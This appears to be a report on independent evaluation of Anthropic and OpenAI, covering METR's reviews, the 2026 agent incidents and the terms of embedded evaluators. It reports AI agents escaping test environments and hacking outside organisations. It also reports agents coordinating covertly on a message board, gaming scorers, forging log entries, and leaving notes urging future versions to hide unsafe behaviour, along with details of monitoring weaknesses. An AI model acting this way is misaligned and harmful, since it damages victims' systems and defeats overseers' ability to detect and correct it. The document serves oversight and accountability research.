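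A journalist rather than a reviewer raised one of the clearest questions about compliance. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set out which abilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised detailed tests for warning signs and that these were still missing.

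Like the dispute over the February 2026 rewrite, this one was partly about whether changing a promise counts as breaking it. Anyone could have raised it by comparing two public documents. METR reviewed the same model later that year, but that review was about sabotage.

### Reviews that depend on good faith

When METR published its first review in October 2025, it warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The record of that review supports the warning. METR caught the mistake about training pressure because Anthropic investigated honestly and reported a result that weakened its own case. A dishonest developer could have repeated its first answer, and METR had no logs of its own to contradict it.

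Interviews offer some protection against false answers from the company, but only if there are enough of them and the company does not choose who takes part. Suppose 10 of 100 relevant employees know that one of the company's answers is false, and would say so if asked. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of exposing the lie, while interviewing fifteen has an 82% chance. These figures are too high for a review that relies on volunteers, because people who know something damaging may be the least likely to come forward, especially if they expect their employer to find out. A reviewer could do better by picking names from a staff list and keeping them secret.

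By late 2026, METR had corrected some of these weaknesses. It had interviewed about fifteen people instead of one, analysed internal data itself, and moved away from agreements that let companies veto its reviews. In the March and May reviews, METR said it wanted companies to have only a right to redact. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, because they had begun work under older terms.

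Better terms of publication protect a reviewer's findings, but they do not help a reviewer who never sees the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, METR's data still came from Anthropic, and a company that wanted to deceive METR could have left out an unfavourable test or an entire model. To detect such an omission, a reviewer would need a source that the company had not prepared for the review, such as the raw records of its computing clusters.

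## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of test and training environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and into other organisations' systems. METR examined both companies that year, but no appointed reviewer discovered these incidents. The incidents offer some evidence about how lapses inside an AI developer come to light, but not about how often they do, because nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered.

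### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face first noticed the July attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's agents had broken in between 11 and 13 July, during cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI did not yet know this. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

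According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. Two days later, in a separate incident, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

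The Medicare incident began earlier and took longer to emerge. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

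Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest faulty test to April.

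| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, searching old records | Anthropic, searching old records |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | Between 21 and 30 July |
| When it told outsiders | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Services Australia on 10 September | The public on 30 July |
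| Delay before the developer knew | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 82–120 days for the earliest tests |
| Further delay before outsiders knew | None for Hugging Face, one day for the public | At least 29 days | At most 9 days |
| Type of commitment involved | Containment | Containment and incident reporting | Containment |

The three discoveries were connected. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public. All three discoveries therefore followed from one alert victim and one alarm about something else.

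Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered what happened. Their claim may be too strong for the Hugging Face case, since Hugging Face had itself found the break-in and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The claim fits the Medicare case better. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

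Outsiders brought at least one other case to light. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found AI agents using a German wiki as a message board, about half of them under names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred from visitor records that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

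### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had at least three chances to discover the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. All three involved an internal store of software packages, which agents were using to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
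- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

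Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Each time, the evidence was available and somebody noticed it. The detection chain failed at recognition in June and then at reporting, because the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

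OpenAI says its detection has since become faster. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, as a result, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Services Australia had waited 83 days. This one success supports the theoretical case for automated alarms over visits of any frequency, though it does not show how many incidents the new alarm misses.

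### When misbehaviour is a broken promise

An agent that breaks into a government website has misbehaved, but whether its developer broke a commitment depends on what the developer promised. If OpenAI had promised that no model under test would reach the internet, the escape itself would be a breach. If it had promised to maintain certain controls and had done so, agents that got past them through an unknown flaw would have shown that the controls were weak, but OpenAI would have kept its promise.

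The bottom row of the table therefore gives only the type of commitment that each incident raises questions about. OpenAI writes that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software store. If it had promised adequate controls, that would count in its favour, but its decision to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store would count against it.

The 29-day delay in telling Services Australia is just as hard to classify. Kwon apologised for it and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also told the inquiry that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures, which suggests it had no fixed deadline. A compliance auditor could have called the delay unreasonable but might have had no rule to cite.

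An outsider would need to know which controls OpenAI had committed to, which of them were working on 8 July, and who approved the restart to decide whether the company broke a promise over the Hugging Face attack. Two organisations sent people into OpenAI to investigate the attack, but the agreed terms excluded most of these questions.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, which made this a short on-site inspection rather than a resident posting. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

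The agreement listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much its security was damaged, or how good its own investigation and planned repairs were. OpenAI also set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore did not check OpenAI's account of how it handled the earlier warnings, and most public information about those warnings still comes from the company.

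The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Other reviewers could also check one set of records against another, though in this case OpenAI had supplied both.

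The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish. The investigators therefore had to give most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, although they saw no specific case. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output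 was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. Without AI, though, the investigators could not have come close to covering the material in the time they had.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had communicated through the message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat.

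The outside account differs from OpenAI's on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents trying to fool the scorer.

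The other difference concerns the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries created by agents. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to notice. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors saw different records from the ones the investigators received. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

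OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, apart from the cuts they marked. They also revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

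### What METR wanted from an investigation

The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation requires, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log every incident in which agents seriously defy their users' or developers' intentions, and wants independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Earlier that year, it had documented 44 incidents across four companies.

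Such an investigation should establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. Ideally, researchers would also retrain models without parts of the training data to see which parts contributed to the behaviour.

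| What METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
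| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI investigation did that within a month. But only OpenAI has examined the causes. It reports that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model, a claim the outside investigators did not test. There is even less independent evidence about the incidents at Anthropic. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no findings from its inquiry into them.

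### What a resident or an auditor might have seen

Neither company had a resident monitor when these incidents happened, so any claim about what one would have noticed is hypothetical. But the dates and records make some outcomes more plausible than others.

At OpenAI, a resident with access to alarms and incident reports would have had three opportunities between late May and early July. The alarm of 27 June might not have helped. OpenAI's specialists had looked into it and let the test continue, and a resident who knew the systems less well would probably have deferred to them. The events of 5 July were easier to interpret. Without much expertise, a resident could have asked who had approved a restart two days after agents took over a shared system, and what evidence they had that it was safe. But asking could have prevented the attack only if someone had to answer before the tests resumed.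 A resident posted with the staff who prepare models for release might not have heard about any of this.

A scheduled audit would probably have missed the 46 days between the first sighting and the attack. A yearly visit on a random day would have had a 13% chance of falling within that period, and a visit every 182 days would have had a 25% chance. The auditor would also have had to read the incident reports and notice what OpenAI's staff had missed.

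METR's reviews in 2026 illustrate the problem. Its four-week examination of agents inside four companies ended on 16 March, 57 days before an OpenAI agent left the first request for help in the software store. METR published the results of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents gained administrator control of the store. More pre-release tests would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

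Without an automated alarm, neither a resident nor an auditor would have had much chance of finding the Medicare breach in June. An auditor who opened 10,000 runs at random out of a billion would have had a one-in-100,000 chance of opening the right one. Searching everything is possible but very expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age. At that rate, the $71 million that METR raised in six months would last at most 142 days. An outside body would therefore probably have to use the developer's computers and AI models for such a search, as METR and Redwood did.

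A resident monitor could have been more useful after 12 August, when the breach was on file but Services Australia had not heard about it. A monitor who read new incident records weekly and had the right to alert the victims could have removed most of the 29-day delay. An auditor arriving in late August could have done the same, but one arriving in October would only have documented the delay.

Anthropic's faulty tests are the strongest case for scheduled audits. An auditor could have tried to reach an outside website from each test environment and might have found the mistake within minutes, if the connection was live that day and the contractor's environment was on the auditor's list. A resident monitor would have had no special advantage unless they ran the same check. The records survived for months, so a later auditor could also have found the break-ins by searching them, but too late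 to prevent the theft or the malware.

Both kinds of monitor would depend on those records being accurate. In the earlier worked example, the danger was that staff might erase or alter them, but at OpenAI the agents were trying to alter them on their own. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Visiting testers can do this work well because it requires skill in attacking the system more than long familiarity with the company, and their findings help whoever later relies on the records.

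## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as staff. By mid-November, both had signed agreements with outsiders. Anthropic's arrangement is fairly close to a resident monitor, while OpenAI's consists mostly of short projects on narrow subjects.

Anthropic acted first. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other developers. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether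 a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both companies also promised the evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI referred to "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. But OpenAI said that a developer and its assessors should agree on scope and access before an assessment starts.

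Neither man defined "employee-like". An ordinary employee can ask almost any colleague a question, search the company's internal messages, and stay until they resign or lose their job. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on these points.

### The terms side by side

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November, 65 days after the essay. The table compares METR's team at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI because both have six people and Apollo has described its terms in detail. Most of the details come from Anthropic's announcement, as reported by CNA and in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and from the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi reprinted.

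| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Systems open | Company computers, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, including unfinished versions; relevant code, training data and records; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
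| Staff contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal messages on Slack; anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; material OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual-property or technical reasons |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers |
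| Funding | Donations; METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power for the tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

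### METR's team at Anthropic

By default, Anthropic employees can share information with METR, such as the fact that a test was skipped, without first asking whether METR is allowed to know, unless the matter involves customers, legal advice or the design of the models.

The exception for model architecture could matter for safety. If Anthropic changed a model's design so that less of its reasoning appeared in writing, searching that reasoning for bad intentions would become less reliable, and METR might have to infer the cause from the results. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic therefore decides whether a reason is strong enough,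 and METR may not know enough about the design to give one.

Clubic also reports that METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could recreate a problem from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where the residents saw rust but the specialists who knew what it could mean worked elsewhere in the same agency. A METR resident who notices something odd should be able to describe it to a colleague outside the team without revealing anything confidential.

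Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and so far METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise these in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

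SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. CNA reports that after the review is finished, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. New evaluators may misread a test or carelessly reveal a secret, but they also have the most to gain from pleasing the company, because Anthropic sees what they write before deciding whether to promote them. Promoting evaluators automatically after, say, a year without a leak would give Anthropic time to judge their care with secrets and give them less reason to be lenient.

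### OpenAI's four assessors

Apollo will examine what it calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to test:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
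- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

There are good reasons to doubt such claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo can compare the training records with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and question versions of it that OpenAI saved partway through training. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not find out when such a habit began or which rewards had reinforced it.

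The rules on talking to staff are much more restrictive. Suppose an engineer who is not on OpenAI's approved list tells an Apollo assessor that a team switched off a monitor for a week in October. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the engineer. Even then, Apollo can't publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. To do that, Apollo would probably need the October monitoring records, which it can see only if that period is within the agreed scope. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said unless it has established the story independently.

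Requiring confirmation makes some sense, because staff can be wrong and OpenAI would find it harder to disown a formal statement than an informal remark. But under the rule on unapproved contacts, OpenAI also learns which employee came forward. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 employees knew that their company had lied, interviewing 15 at random had an 82% chance of exposing the lie. If the company chooses the 15 and leaves out those 10, the chance is zero. The company could leave them out by accident if it approved the people with the most technical knowledge.

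METR has a different task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring. The two were still discussing the scope of that second assessment in November. In a footnote quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

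Transluce has six weeks to judge whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough and cover enough. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit is serious because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had a blind spot for a similar model, Transluce could not tell the public.

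Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Goodfire therefore works largely for the company it is assessing. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

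### Commitments or model behaviour

Amodei's pledge put checking the company's commitments first among the evaluators' tasks. Few of the engagements announced so far include it.

| Engagement | What it examines | Does it check commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It can: METR may publish on Anthropic's practices, and Amodei's pledge names this task |
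| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August Risk Report | No, it reviews the company's argument about risk |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model abilities and whether models behave as intended | Not in the work announced so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | No, although its findings could show that safeguards are weaker than OpenAI believes |
| METR at OpenAI | Behaviour in one large training run | No; the planned monitoring assessment might |
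| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Not yet; a second project in 2027 might |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | No |

thezvi makes the same criticism of OpenAI's programme, and says that none of the four assessments covers the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

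Suppose OpenAI had promised to finish its alignment tests before engineers used a new model. Transluce could find the tests excellent, and METR could find the model well behaved, without either noticing that engineers had started using the model a week too early. Someone would have to compare the date the tests finished with the date engineers first used the model. That is much easier than judging whether a model is secretly working against its developers, so OpenAI could add it to one of the existing engagements with little extra work.

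Transluce's second project comes closest to doing this. OpenAI and Transluce intend to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a broader assessment, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI's policy requires it to delay a release after a certain test result, Transluce might be able to see whether it did.

Assessments of model behaviour can still supply facts needed to judge compliance. In earlier work on automated research at Anthropic, for example, METR found it plausible that models had crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. But someone then has to look up what the company promised to do in that case and find out whether it did. METR's resident team at Anthropic appears to have the access to take both steps, while OpenAI's assessors would have to negotiate a new scope to find out whether the company had kept its promise.

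### The gap between the pledge and the terms

OpenAI says it offers its assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. They receive material that few outsiders have ever seen, such as source code and records of unfinished training runs. But many AI safety researchers say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

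Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She thinks employees matter because they can point out what an outsider has missed. Slack could be useful for the same reason, since someone on a team that skipped a test may have told a colleague there was no time to run it.

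OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and can request formal statements about things they have heard informally. The company presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Altman and other executives signed in September. According to thezvi, the programme plausibly meets the accord, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

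Altman's pledge is a safety commitment that anyone can check by comparing two public texts. The November terms clearly allow less time and less contact with staff than an employee would have. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because Altman set no date and the company calls this a first phase. Apollo described its own project as an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. The next round of agreements will be a better test, especially if OpenAI has defined "employee-like" by then.

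### The argument over publication

Both companies promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, then negotiated over how much to give. As late as 5 October, they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might carry proprietary information to a rival. One of the sources said the companies had considered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

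Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of the sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October, a week before the company announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

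The two companies and the evaluators agree that some information has to stay secret, but a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. For example, a new training method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to competitors, but an outsider would also need to see it to judge whether AI development is getting out of hand. In METR's earlier work on automated research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

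OpenAI's terms have become more generous over a short period:

- In June, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and gave the company a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
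- In November, OpenAI accepted that Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how redactions affect them.

Under the June terms, a reader could not have known whether OpenAI's staff had changed the text. Apollo's terms improve on this, because a reader should at least learn when a conclusion rests on evidence that OpenAI removed. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence, and other experts then can't check Apollo's reasoning.

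Evaluators have tried to set common terms of their own. In September, they issued an open letter with their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

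Measured against these conditions, Anthropic's agreement with METR does well on control of findings and on access, apart from the excluded categories. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo falls short on private interviews and only partly meets the first condition, because Apollo controls its conclusions but not what evidence it can publish. Common minimum terms would also help evaluators in negotiations, because a developer could no longer turn to whichever evaluator accepts the tightest restrictions.

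### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more violations when the researchers stopped plants from choosing their own auditors and changed how the auditors were paid. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it comes at a cost. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report might not be invited back.

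Under Anthropic's standard for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. The operational part is harder to meet because METR depends on Anthropic for access.

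Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest than METR. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work includes testing models and trying to make them misbehave. But Anthropic and Accenture are also commercial partners, and Tom's Hardware reports that each has committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture would therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic even if Faculty's staff were entirely honest. METR could lose its access after a critical report, but a critical report from Faculty could also lose Accenture a partnership worth far more than any evaluation.

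Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. As of October, Anthropic was still working out what its evaluators from Faculty could see and how they would report. Anthropic could partly address the problem of trust by having another evaluator repeat a random share of Faculty's tests, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

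Some critics think private evaluators can't solve this problem. Tom's Hardware reports that they compare the arrangement to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate the companies instead. Amodei also sees a role for government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November 2026 essay, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

Anthropic compares its programme to the resident examiners at large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a supervisor sends the bank examiners, and a bank can't choose its supervisor or ask it to leave. Resident examiners can also give way to the bank or fail to act, as the New York Fed's record suggests, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

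### Six people and a whole company

METR's team at Anthropic is also much smaller than the Federal Reserve's teams at large banks, which had 15 to 20 staff each in 2014. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the programme but warned that employee-level access comes with an employee-level volume of documents. A small team that also designs its own tests could spend most of its time keeping up with them, and some things would go unreviewed. John Strand, who runs a security company, called the programme the best news he had seen all week.

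The Portuguese bank inspections took 153,000 hours for eight banking groups, or about 19,000 hours per group, and covered only corporate loans. Six people working 1,800 hours a year would need about 21 months to put in 19,000 hours at a single AI developer, which would have replaced its models several times by then.

Whether six people are enough depends on the task. American nuclear plants have as few as two resident inspectors each, but visiting specialists and a regional office support them. Six people could probably compare the dates of tests and releases, read every new incident report, and follow up complaints from staff. They could not search every training run for misbehaviour without AI tools, and METR's experience with the Hugging Face transcripts shows that such tools make mistakes that people can overlook. It might therefore be best for a small team to start with Anthropic's commitments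 and leave the wider search for misbehaviour to automated monitoring, which the team would test periodically.

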